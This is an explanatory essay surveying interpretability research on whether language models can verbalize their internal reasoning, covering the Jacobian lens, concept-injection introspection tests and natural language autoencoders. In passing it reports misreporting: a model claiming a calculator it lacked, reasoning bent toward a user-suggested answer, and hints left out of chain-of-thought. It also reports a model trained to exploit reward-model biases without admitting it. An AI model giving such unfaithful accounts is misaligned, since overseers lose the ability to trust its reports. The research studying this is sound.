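Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, finding answers in a passage and telling whether a sentence was grammatical. But its scores on translation, summarising, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic says that Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order functions.

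Without the J-space, most of the model's next-word predictions on ordinary text changed little. The ones that changed often depended on something the model had inferred about the passage but not stated, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model's writing stayed fluent but became more generic.

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, removing the J-space did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the written steps hold results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. The rule that exempted likely next tokens from removal may also have helped, because a result such as "42" is a likely next token just before the model writes it.

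A model may sometimes have the answer before it writes out its reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma to reason step by step and used the J-lens to look for the final answer before the reasoning began. They counted only questions Gemma got right. The answer was the top word somewhere in the activations for 92% of questions about a single fact, 63% of tasks such as deduction and tracking objects, and 43% of questions that combined two facts. The figure was 5% for puzzles about putting several objects in order, which was below the rate for a wrong answer. Gemma apparently had to write out the steps to solve those. The researchers did not edit the activations, so they can't tell whether the early answers influenced the later ones.

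### Capacity and the remaining variance

The J-space is small. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active above chance, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activation. They represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words appear together. After the model read "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at once across all the workspace layers, and one or two at any single layer.

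Two tasks can also compete for this space. When the model had to hold a topic such as citrus fruit in mind while solving an arithmetic problem and copying a sentence, the correct result ranked near the top of the lens output in 72% of trials, compared with 95% for the arithmetic alone. The topic and the result almost never appeared at the same token.

Finding at least 90% of the variance outside the J-space doesn't show that most of the thinking happens there, because variance doesn't measure how much a signal matters to the reasoning. A model needs to track grammar, formatting and position at every token, and that information can account for much of the variance. Small signals can also have large effects. For example, later layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones.

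To see what the rest contains, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into a large set of features. After excluding features that only predict the next word, they found that at most about 15% of the features aligned with a few J-lens vectors. The features least aligned with the J-space mainly represented syntax and bookkeeping, such as the counter in a loop that runs backwards, the first digit of a page range in a citation, or a section heading in an academic paper.

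That is evidence against a large store of unspoken insight, but it isn't conclusive. Sparse autoencoders divide activations imperfectly, so a feature may mix content from inside and outside the J-space. People also recognise a page number more easily than a half-formed theory.

### What the lens misses

The two-step questions are an easy test for the lens because researchers chose intermediate steps with simple names. In a broader test, they replaced one country, month, animal or number with another and asked four different questions about each kind. The right new answer came first in only 76 of 192 swaps, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases, while number swaps failed in all 48.

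Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. For numbers, the model may calculate outside the J-space, or it may represent numbers in a workspace that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match. The swaps can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would count as reasoning outside the verbalizable part.

Gemma's activations can contain information that the lens misses. When Zahedi and colleagues used the lens to swap words in antonym and translation tasks, at most 7% of the edits worked. Copying the entire activation from a prompt with the new word worked in 80% to 88% of cases, so the activation did contain the information. The words that the lens read worst tended to have many meanings. The lens averages over a thousand contexts, which preserves a word's consistent effects, but a word like "flat" has different effects in different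 contexts.

The J-lens is also limited by its vocabulary, because it has one vector per token and many concepts take several tokens. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photo", which could be part of "photoperiodism" or of other words. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension, the template lens, from the average activations just before each of about 12,700 common words. It could read "photosynthesis" in full. Using it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the ordinary J-lens could not do with fragments of the names. But someone must choose the words in advance, and the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

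Nanda and two of his students found an example of how the lens's output may depend on the vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". In their replication, these phrases appeared in the lens when the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as a line that might be prose or the start of a song. Pushing the activations away from the phrases made the model worse at working out the context. These results are preliminary, but if they hold up, the lens could miss the same kind of state with an English vocabulary because no single token expresses it.

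A list of words also leaves out the relations between concepts. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are connected, and the same three words could accompany a correct inference or a confused one. An agent's theory about why an experiment failed would consist mostly of such relations.

The lens shows almost nothing intelligible in roughly the first third of the layers. A test that didn't use the lens suggests that the model itself changes around that depth. When Gurnee and colleagues fed in a mixture of two country names, the early activations reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, they settled sharply on one country or the other. This doesn't show that the earlier layers hold nothing the model could verbalize.

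When one lens shows nothing meaningful, another may still find readable content. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested this on Ouro-2.6B, a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation in the first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, words with a clear meaning appeared from the second loop. For a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, the first loop showed "boots" and "footwear", and the second showed "Italy". The first lens had missed this content because it failed to carry it across the boundary between loops.

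### Hunches and the right question

Lee's argument depends on there being something that a model uses but could not put into words if asked. Line length is not an example, because the model could report it when the researchers asked. Gurnee and colleagues found the same with style, which is closer to Lee's case of recognising an author. The model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", while the name of the dialect was largely absent from the lens. When they asked which dialect it was, the name appeared in the lens as the model read the same words. They got similar results for register and tone.

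However, these properties all have common names, which the researchers knew before they began. The combination of cues that identifies a writer may have no name. The experiments don't show whether the model could bring such a combination into the J-space or only the writer's name. They do show that reasoning with nameable concepts is largely verbalizable, and that a model can often make automatic knowledge verbalizable when a question requires it.

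When an agent writes its own notes, what it is asked to write therefore matters. An agent told to list the remaining tasks has no reason to mention a pattern it has been following automatically. A question about the pattern might give it a reason, but someone has to know enough to ask.

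## Models' explanations compared with their internal computation

When someone asks a model how it reached an answer, it nearly always gives an explanation. The explanation may describe what happened in its activations, or it may be a confabulation, a fluent account generated from context. Nobody can tell which from the explanation alone, so researchers either trace a computation and then ask the model about it, or alter the activations and ask the model whether it detects a change.

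### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to the capital of Texas, and also how it adds numbers. When they asked for 36 + 59 in one word, Claude answered 95. The attribution graph shows two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other path deals only with the last digits. It contains a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Later features combine the two results to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

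When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method, which schools teach, is correct, but it isn't the one the graph shows.

The researchers also found the last-digit feature active in text that doesn't mention addition. In a list of scientific references, Claude has to predict the year of publication after the volume number. For volume 36 of a journal that started in 1960, the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998, which shows that it uses the feature outside arithmetic questions too.

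Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learns to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, written by people who carry the 1. Its circuits for adding developed because they produced right answers, and no text in the training data described them. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic interpretability researcher, told Scientific American that people may not really know how they do sums in their heads either.

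This result comes from one question to an older model, and another wording might have produced a better account. But the true account fits in a paragraph, so its length did not prevent the model from giving it. Claude may do this computation outside the J-space, which would be consistent with the failed attempts to change its answers by swapping numbers there.

### Injected thoughts

A single concept should be easier to report than a sum, which takes several steps. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested this by adding concepts to Claude's activations. He built a vector for a word such as "bread", much as Gurnee and colleagues later built theirs. He then added a multiple of the vector to the residual stream about two thirds of the way through the layers while Claude read and answered a question.

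In the prompt, Lindsey told Claude that researchers can inject thoughts and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. He counted a trial as a success only if Claude reported an injection before naming the concept. If Claude had named the concept first, it might have written "bread" without detecting anything and then inferred the injection from its own output.

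At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the production models, including Opus 4.1, falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Its success also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. He told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because Claude's training had never included such a task and it had to do all the introspection in one forward pass.

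*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) objects that, in yes-or-no tests of this kind, an injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey had checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Claude unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, and Claude did not say yes more often.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) found further evidence against the objection in the open model Gemma 3 27B. They injected a vector for the difference between two concepts, then the same vector with its sign reversed. If detection came from a single direction that favours yes, only one of the two could trigger it, because the other would push the model towards no. For pairs of concepts that Gemma was fairly good at noticing, both versions triggered detection 23% of the time.

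### Noticing a concept and naming it

Some open models notice injected concepts more often than Opus 4.1 succeeded in Lindsey's test, though Lindsey also required the model to name the concept correctly. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two open models, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026). Qwen3-235B noticed up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B noticed 31.7%, and neither raised a false alarm.

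Lederman and Mahowald found that models use different mechanisms to detect an injected concept and to name it. Injecting a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to mention bread whatever the question is, so this tendency alone can produce the correct name.

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma detects an injected concept. By default, a group of features they call gates pushes the model to answer that it detects nothing. An injection activates other features in the layers just above it, and these suppress the gates. The features activated differ between concepts, but they act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers.

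Gemma doesn't have this skill after its original training on text, when it claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Models learned to tell the difference in a later stage, when developers trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. But later training also seems to suppress the skill, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points, even for concepts the researchers had not used to train it, and did not add false alarms.

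Direct training also helps models report their internal states. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts and then correctly named "volcano", a concept it had never seen in that training. A model's failure to report something when asked is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't learn to report it.

If a concept in an agent's activations makes it write the right word, the word gets into its notes, so for an agent that writes notes it hardly matters whether naming the concept counts as introspection. The agent's account of where the concept came from is less reliable, as another of Lindsey's experiments shows. He asked Claude for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote its reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called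 it an accident. If he also injected "bread" into its activations before that reply, Claude more often said it had meant it, and invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

Injecting the concept after the reply did not have a similar effect, so Claude must have used its earlier activations through the KV cache. Its claim about its intention therefore depended on a real internal state, although Lindsey had put it there. The explanation that followed did not depend on such a state.

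### Whether noticing is introspection

Lindsey's definition of introspection has four conditions. A report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The dependence must be internal, so a model that works out its state by reading its own output doesn't qualify. Finally, the model must represent internally that it is in that state, not just translate the state into words. Claude's account of 36 + 59 fails the first condition. The injection experiments address the first three, but Lindsey acknowledges that they give only indirect evidence for the last.

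Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, focus on that gap. They accept that the injection test requires privileged access, meaning access to internal states that the model could not work out from the prompt. Nothing in the prompt reveals whether there was an injection. But they argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires one of the model's internal states to be about another. A simple program could detect injections reliably by reporting tampering whenever an activation grew too large, without introspecting in that sense.

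To find out what models notice, the researchers added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both done well on the ordinary test, but when given only the original two answers, both often reported an injection on these trials too. When manipulation through the prompt was offered as a third answer, Llama did little better than guessing and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nobody had interfered. Both results are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

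Some other tests of introspection don't require privileged access. In one, researchers label sentences according to a model's activations, show the model some examples, and ask it to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the token vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has processed them. It predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In a second test, models were asked how strongly they held a fact that the prompt contradicted, with three possible labels. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier given only the names involved.

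Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell an injection from a misleading prompt. They note that Lindsey defined introspection by what a model can do, so part of the dispute is about how much the word implies. They want evidence about the mechanism and cite Macar and colleagues' circuit as a first step. The circuit shows that detection involves more than a bias towards answering yes. But the features that suppress the default "no" respond to many kinds of disturbance, so they could just as well be a general anomaly detector.

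Experts read these results differently. Lederman was astonished that a model could notice tampering at all. Lindsey guessed, in Scientific American, that Claude is more likely than not making things up when asked about its conscious experience. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors explain much of what looks like introspection in open models, and that researchers inside the leading companies now have to show that their models are different. Human introspection doesn't provide a settled standard for comparison. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some scholars closely link introspection in people to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

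An injected concept is also unusual because a researcher chose it, it has a name, and it is unrelated to the surrounding text. A hunch that forms during a task would fit its context, so a mechanism that detects anomalies might miss it. A model could therefore score perfectly on the injection test and still be unable to report its ordinary reasoning.

### A fact that the model uses only for some questions

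Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B short lists of characters and their traits, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." As the model read about Bob, its activations held his trait and also a copy of Alice's. Probes could read both, but in nearly unrelated directions, so the copy of Alice's trait was in a different format from Bob's.

The researchers then tested how the model uses each version by taking activations from a list in which Alice was tall and putting them into a list in which she was funny. Replacing the activations at Alice's tokens made the model more likely to say that the list included someone tall. The answer hardly changed when they replaced the activations at Bob's tokens, which held the copy. The copy also had no effect when the model had to name the tall character.

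Yet the model does use the copy. When the researchers asked who came after Alice, replacing the activations that held copies shifted the answer towards a different character. When they edited the copy so that the previous character's trait clashed with the current one's, the model became more likely to say that two neighbours in the list had opposite traits. Bogdan and Lindsey cautiously compare this to blindsight, a condition in which people respond to things they can't report seeing.

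This is a clear case of a model using information that it can't draw on for a direct answer. The limit applies only to one stored copy of the fact, since the model can still answer that Alice is tall by using the earlier words about her. The parts of the model that compare neighbours can use the information in that copy, but the parts that answer direct questions can't.

The limit causes mistakes when one word in a sentence applies to two people, as "food" does in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about who did what. Most models were nearly perfect when each person had a separate sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did well on the combined version, so newer models may be able to avoid the problem. A model that writes out its reasoning can also split the sentence in two before it answers.

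### Leaving something out and being unable to say it

A chain of thought can also misdescribe the computation behind an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do without a tool, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. When the user suggested an answer to a problem that involved the same cosine, Claude's written working looked like ordinary mathematics, but the attribution graph showed that it had chosen its steps to arrive at the suggested answer.

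In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often reasoning models leave out what decided their answer. They put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, averaged over several kinds of hint.

These omissions are poor evidence that a model can't put its reasoning into words, because the hint is a sentence in the prompt that any of these models could repeat. Whether a model can detect that the hint changed its answer is a harder question, because that requires information about what it would have answered without the hint. Researchers can get this information by running the question again with the hint removed, but the model has only the original run.

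The addition case is closer to inability, because Claude tried to explain how it got the answer but described a different method. The copy of Alice's trait is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the information directly and the model's answers to direct questions stayed the same. In both cases, people with access to the activations could describe in a few sentences what the model did not report. This supports the claim that models use some information they can't report, but not the claim that tools can't read that information or that it can't be put into words. Some researchers have therefore trained separate models to describe activations.

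For Lee's agents, a wrong explanation may do more harm than a missing one. Suppose an agent drops a line of experiments because of a pattern it has picked up in the results, but records a textbook reason for the decision. Its successor may check that reason, find that it doesn't apply, and restart the experiments.

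## Translating activations into sentences

The Jacobian lens produces a list of words, which can't show how one idea relates to another as a sentence can. An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes in another model's activation in place of a word and describes it in ordinary English. If the descriptions are accurate, a person could use them to follow a model's unspoken reasoning, and a program could use them to fill in what an agent left out of its notes. But a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, so researchers have to establish that the content came from the activation and not from a guess.

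### Asking a second model about an activation

The simplest methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, need no training. Researchers copy an activation from a model as it processes a text, then paste it over the activation at one position in a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is". The model continues the second prompt as if it had computed the copied activation itself. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-4B. Patchscopes and SelfIE answers scored only 0.06 to 0.07 for overlap with the wording of the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. Methods trained to read activations scored 0.20 to 0.26.

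LatentQA trains a model to read activations by using questions with known answers. For example, researchers instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics and record its activations during the conversation. They then train a second copy of the model to answer questions about what the first model is doing, based on those activations. Activation oracles extend this training to yes-or-no questions on many subjects and to predicting the words before or after the activation.

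Predictive Concept Decoders use two networks to answer a question from a model's activation. The first reduces the activation to a short list of concepts from a large learned set, and the second answers using only that list. This lets researchers check which concepts an answer depends on, although they still have to work out what each concept means.

Like probes, these trained readers need examples for which researchers already know what the activation encodes, so researchers cannot train them on a theory that no one has yet stated.

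### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a verbalizer without known answers. Their method, which Anthropic published in May, checks a description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study:

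1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with one activation h in place of a token. It writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all.
2. The reconstructor receives only those passages. It has the model's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a final linear step, and it outputs a vector ĥ, its estimate of h.

Training tries to make the average squared distance between the two vectors, ‖h − ĥ‖², as small as possible. To report how well this works, the researchers compare the error with that of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

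variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, the squared error is 0.08 for each, and the variance explained is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. If it always returned the average, the variance explained would be 0.

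The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which each step changes its weights to reduce the reconstruction error. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is a series of separate word choices, so it uses reinforcement learning instead. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its reconstruction error. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely.

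At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never seen an activation in the place of a word. The researchers therefore trained both parts on example summaries before using reinforcement learning. To make the summaries, they cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features of each text a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

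A description can yield a low reconstruction error without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the style learned there keep the descriptions in English. The warm start also affects their content, because the verbalizer is first trained on another model's guesses about the activations.

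An NLA doesn't receive a question, so it has one less clue to guess from. The activation oracles trained for comparison do receive one, and rewording it could shift their scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked to explain a response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, made up a story about memorable brand names.

### Editing a planned rhyme

To test whether a description is related to what the model does next, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the way Claude plans rhymes. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Claude wrote any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

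The researchers edited this description by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ. Then they added it to Claude's activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The factor α sets the size of the edit relative to the activation. When α was 0.5 or more, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat.

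This result shows that the description contained something about the plan that the reconstructor could turn into a useful direction. But a vector made from text about mice might only make the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the edited words didn't appear in the answer. A system prompt told Claude it would be rewarded for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting vector at a single token, Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. Claude's behaviour in this test was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

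Both experiments also involve plans or beliefs that are easy to state, so they don't show that the method can reveal reasoning the model could not have reported.

### True themes and false details

The description of the rabbit plan also contained a heading and a request for help with a poem, neither of which was in the prompt. Such confabulation is common. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out checkable claims in NLA descriptions of ordinary texts and compare them with the text. The descriptions got general themes right more often than specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description might get the subject right but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

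Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to verify individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and treating what they suggest as hypotheses to check by other means. They have used NLAs this way in audits of Claude models.

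This limits what an NLA could add to an agent's notes. If an experiment failed because of one temperature setting, the NLA's description might correctly mention laboratory conditions but name the wrong setting. Readers can catch false claims about the original text by checking it, but a false claim about what the model was working out is much harder to catch because nothing in the text contradicts it.

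### Privileged information

A description can be accurate without revealing anything about the model that produced the activation. If a verbalizer infers that the prompt was about France and adds that the capital is Paris, it may be using its own knowledge of geography. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the verbalizer's own knowledge from privileged information, by which they mean information about a model that someone can get from its activations but not from its input.

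They began with six question sets that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalizers, with questions such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original prompt and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Method | What the reader receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
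|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Activations at every position | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary question | The text of the prompt | 64% | 68% |

The verbalizers did no better on average than a model that had never seen the activations, so a good score on these tests doesn't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the input. The researchers also trained a separate model to rebuild the prompt from the activations, then had a language model answer the questions from the rebuilt text alone. With activations from every position, this did about as well as LatentQA on most of the tasks. A verbalizer could also be rebuilding the prompt internally and answering from that, since activations almost always determine the prompt.

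A fairer test requires facts that the model under study has learned and the verbalizer has not. Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained a model on their biographies. They then tested whether verbalizers not trained on these biographies could read the facts from the model's activations. LatentQA and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six kinds of fact.

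In the reverse test, the researchers trained a verbalizer on invented biographies and gave it activations from a model that knew nothing about these people. It still got between 12% and 50% of the answers right, depending on the method and the kind of fact. The verbalizer must have remembered those answers or guessed them from among the labels it had learned.

These were 8-billion-parameter models, and the study did not test NLAs. Other results show that verbalizers sometimes recover information that is not in the input. The developers of activation oracles report that these tools can find secrets that a model learned in training and that appear nowhere in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar with NLAs. They studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's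 answers during training. The model had also learned to exploit these biases without admitting it. An NLA trained only on ordinary text described the model's behaviour as exploiting known biases, and sometimes named the Oxford study.

The conversations did not mention the study, so the NLA was not just summarising the input. But its verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so its weights held the same knowledge. By Li and colleagues' standard, a clean test would use a verbalizer copied from the model before it was trained on the invented documents.

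There is some evidence that the activation still mattered. When the researchers trained an NLA on a later layer, its output named specific biases but no longer mentioned reward models. That verbalizer had the same background knowledge, so if this were the whole explanation, changing the layer should have made little difference. Earlier work on this model had also found a feature for reward-model bias around the middle layers but none in later ones.

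### Describing silent solutions to maths problems

Maths problems that a model solves without writing out its working directly test whether verbalizers can read reasoning. Researchers ran this test on the publicly available NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, using about 900 competition problems from Greenblatt's collection. Each model had to answer immediately. Its NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer, taken from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Another model graded the description on whether it contained the method, the intermediate values, the answer and a coherent line of reasoning.

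The descriptions rarely contained a coherent solution, though some came close. Asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma correctly answered 2. The description contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, along with some irrelevant material. Many other descriptions included a plausible method or a relevant number among several unrelated ones.

Even a good description is hard to interpret. Gemma's answer that an octagon has 20 diagonals was correct, and the description gave the general formula, n(n − 3)/2, which works out as 8 × 5 / 2 = 20. But the description contained no intermediate values, and Gemma may have retrieved the answer from memory, with the formula as an associated fact, rather than calculating it.

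Wrong answers are more informative, because a verbalizer that merely reconstructs the problem and solves it would describe the right method. Only two of 763 wrong answers by Gemma came with a reasonably clear description of the mistake. In the better case, the problem was to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The correct answer is 6, since 65 and 63 are both composite, but Gemma answered 561. According to the description, Gemma was looking for the smallest composite number that passes a certain test for primes, and that number is indeed 561.

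The researchers rewrote the description to state the actual problem, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. With that vector added, Gemma answered 6. The controls undermine this as evidence that the description had identified the mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 could easily guess the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone, and vectors made for other problems also corrected Gemma's answer to this one 17% of the time. Across 65 wrong answers that seemed good candidates for correction, the vector made for the same problem fixed 11, and a vector made for a random other problem fixed 10.

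The reconstructions don't settle the question either. If the descriptions contained real working, they should let the reconstructor rebuild the activation better than working made up from the problem and the answer, but they did not. On these problems, Qwen's NLA had a larger average error than always returning the average activation would give, though much of this came from one constant bias. Its reconstructions could distinguish different problems but hardly reflected a change to the key number in a problem.

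These failures may come partly from the test. Gemma solved only 15% of the full set, so many of its answers may have been guesses with no reasoning behind them. A single activation also captures only one stage of the reasoning. In Claude's silent arithmetic, each result appeared at a later layer than the one before, so a description of one layer would probably have missed some of them. The results show that current public NLAs don't reliably read such reasoning, but they leave open whether a better verbalizer could.

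### What a good reconstruction proves

Two critiques from October 2026 argue that the problem lies in what NLA training rewards. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains what the state does. For example, a description might say that a state is active on words such as "sorry", and that in this state the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. The second part affects the reward only if its wording changes the reconstructed vector, so a false explanation whose wording produced the same vector would get the same reward.

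The reconstructor's design supports this point. It contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from, but an activation has its effects through the layers after that, so the reward cannot directly test a claim about those effects.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that was given a warm start on implausible statements. After training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA. A judge rated only 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's statements plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

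The other critique, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), makes the argument mathematically. If the verbalizer swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, every reconstruction would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would get the wrong animal. The same holds for any consistent swap of one text for another, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand a description correctly.

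That statement is about what is possible, so Denamganaï also measured what readers can learn from the NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. Each test began with a short, true account of a conversation. A language model then wrote up to eight false versions, changing one or two details in each. A judge, also a language model, read the NLA's description of an activation near the end of the conversation and picked the account that best matched it.

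Some false versions are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï also ran the judge with the description of a different conversation. The gain is the share of the distance between that baseline and a perfect score that the correct description makes up. For Qwen, the judge ranked the true account above 61.5% of the false ones with the right description and 56.3% with the wrong one:

gain = (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 12%

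The gain was 26% for Gemma's NLA, and nearly 100% for both models when the judge read the transcript itself. The descriptions were much more useful for telling conversations apart. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the judge using Qwen's descriptions ranked the true account above 86% of them. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction, because the descriptions identify an activation without giving reliable details about it.

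A second experiment tested whether the NLAs' descriptions would show that a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. Denamganaï ran the same multiple-choice questions with and without the hint to find out when it had. Linear probes could partly detect this from the activations, with AUCs of about 0.72 for Qwen and between 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma, so the activations contained information about why the model gave its answer. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

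### Paraphrases, checks and better training

There is little sign that the verbalizer and reconstructor have developed a private code, though in principle they could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. These changes would probably have destroyed a code hidden in the choice or order of words. Denamganaï tested two NLAs, one for Qwen and one for Gemma, by giving each one's descriptions to the other's reconstructor. For Qwen's descriptions, the other reconstructor could tell true accounts from false ones as well as Qwen's own could. Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage in some tests, but both NLAs did poorly, so a private code doesn't explain the failures.

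Paraphrase tests show that the ordinary meaning of the words carries the information, but not that the descriptions are true. To test whether they are true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use independent checks, such as steering the model or inspecting its training data. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are missing where they matter most. If a model is described as secretly pursuing a goal, nobody has a record of its goals to compare with the description. This is a form of the problem with reporters that imitate what a person would conclude.

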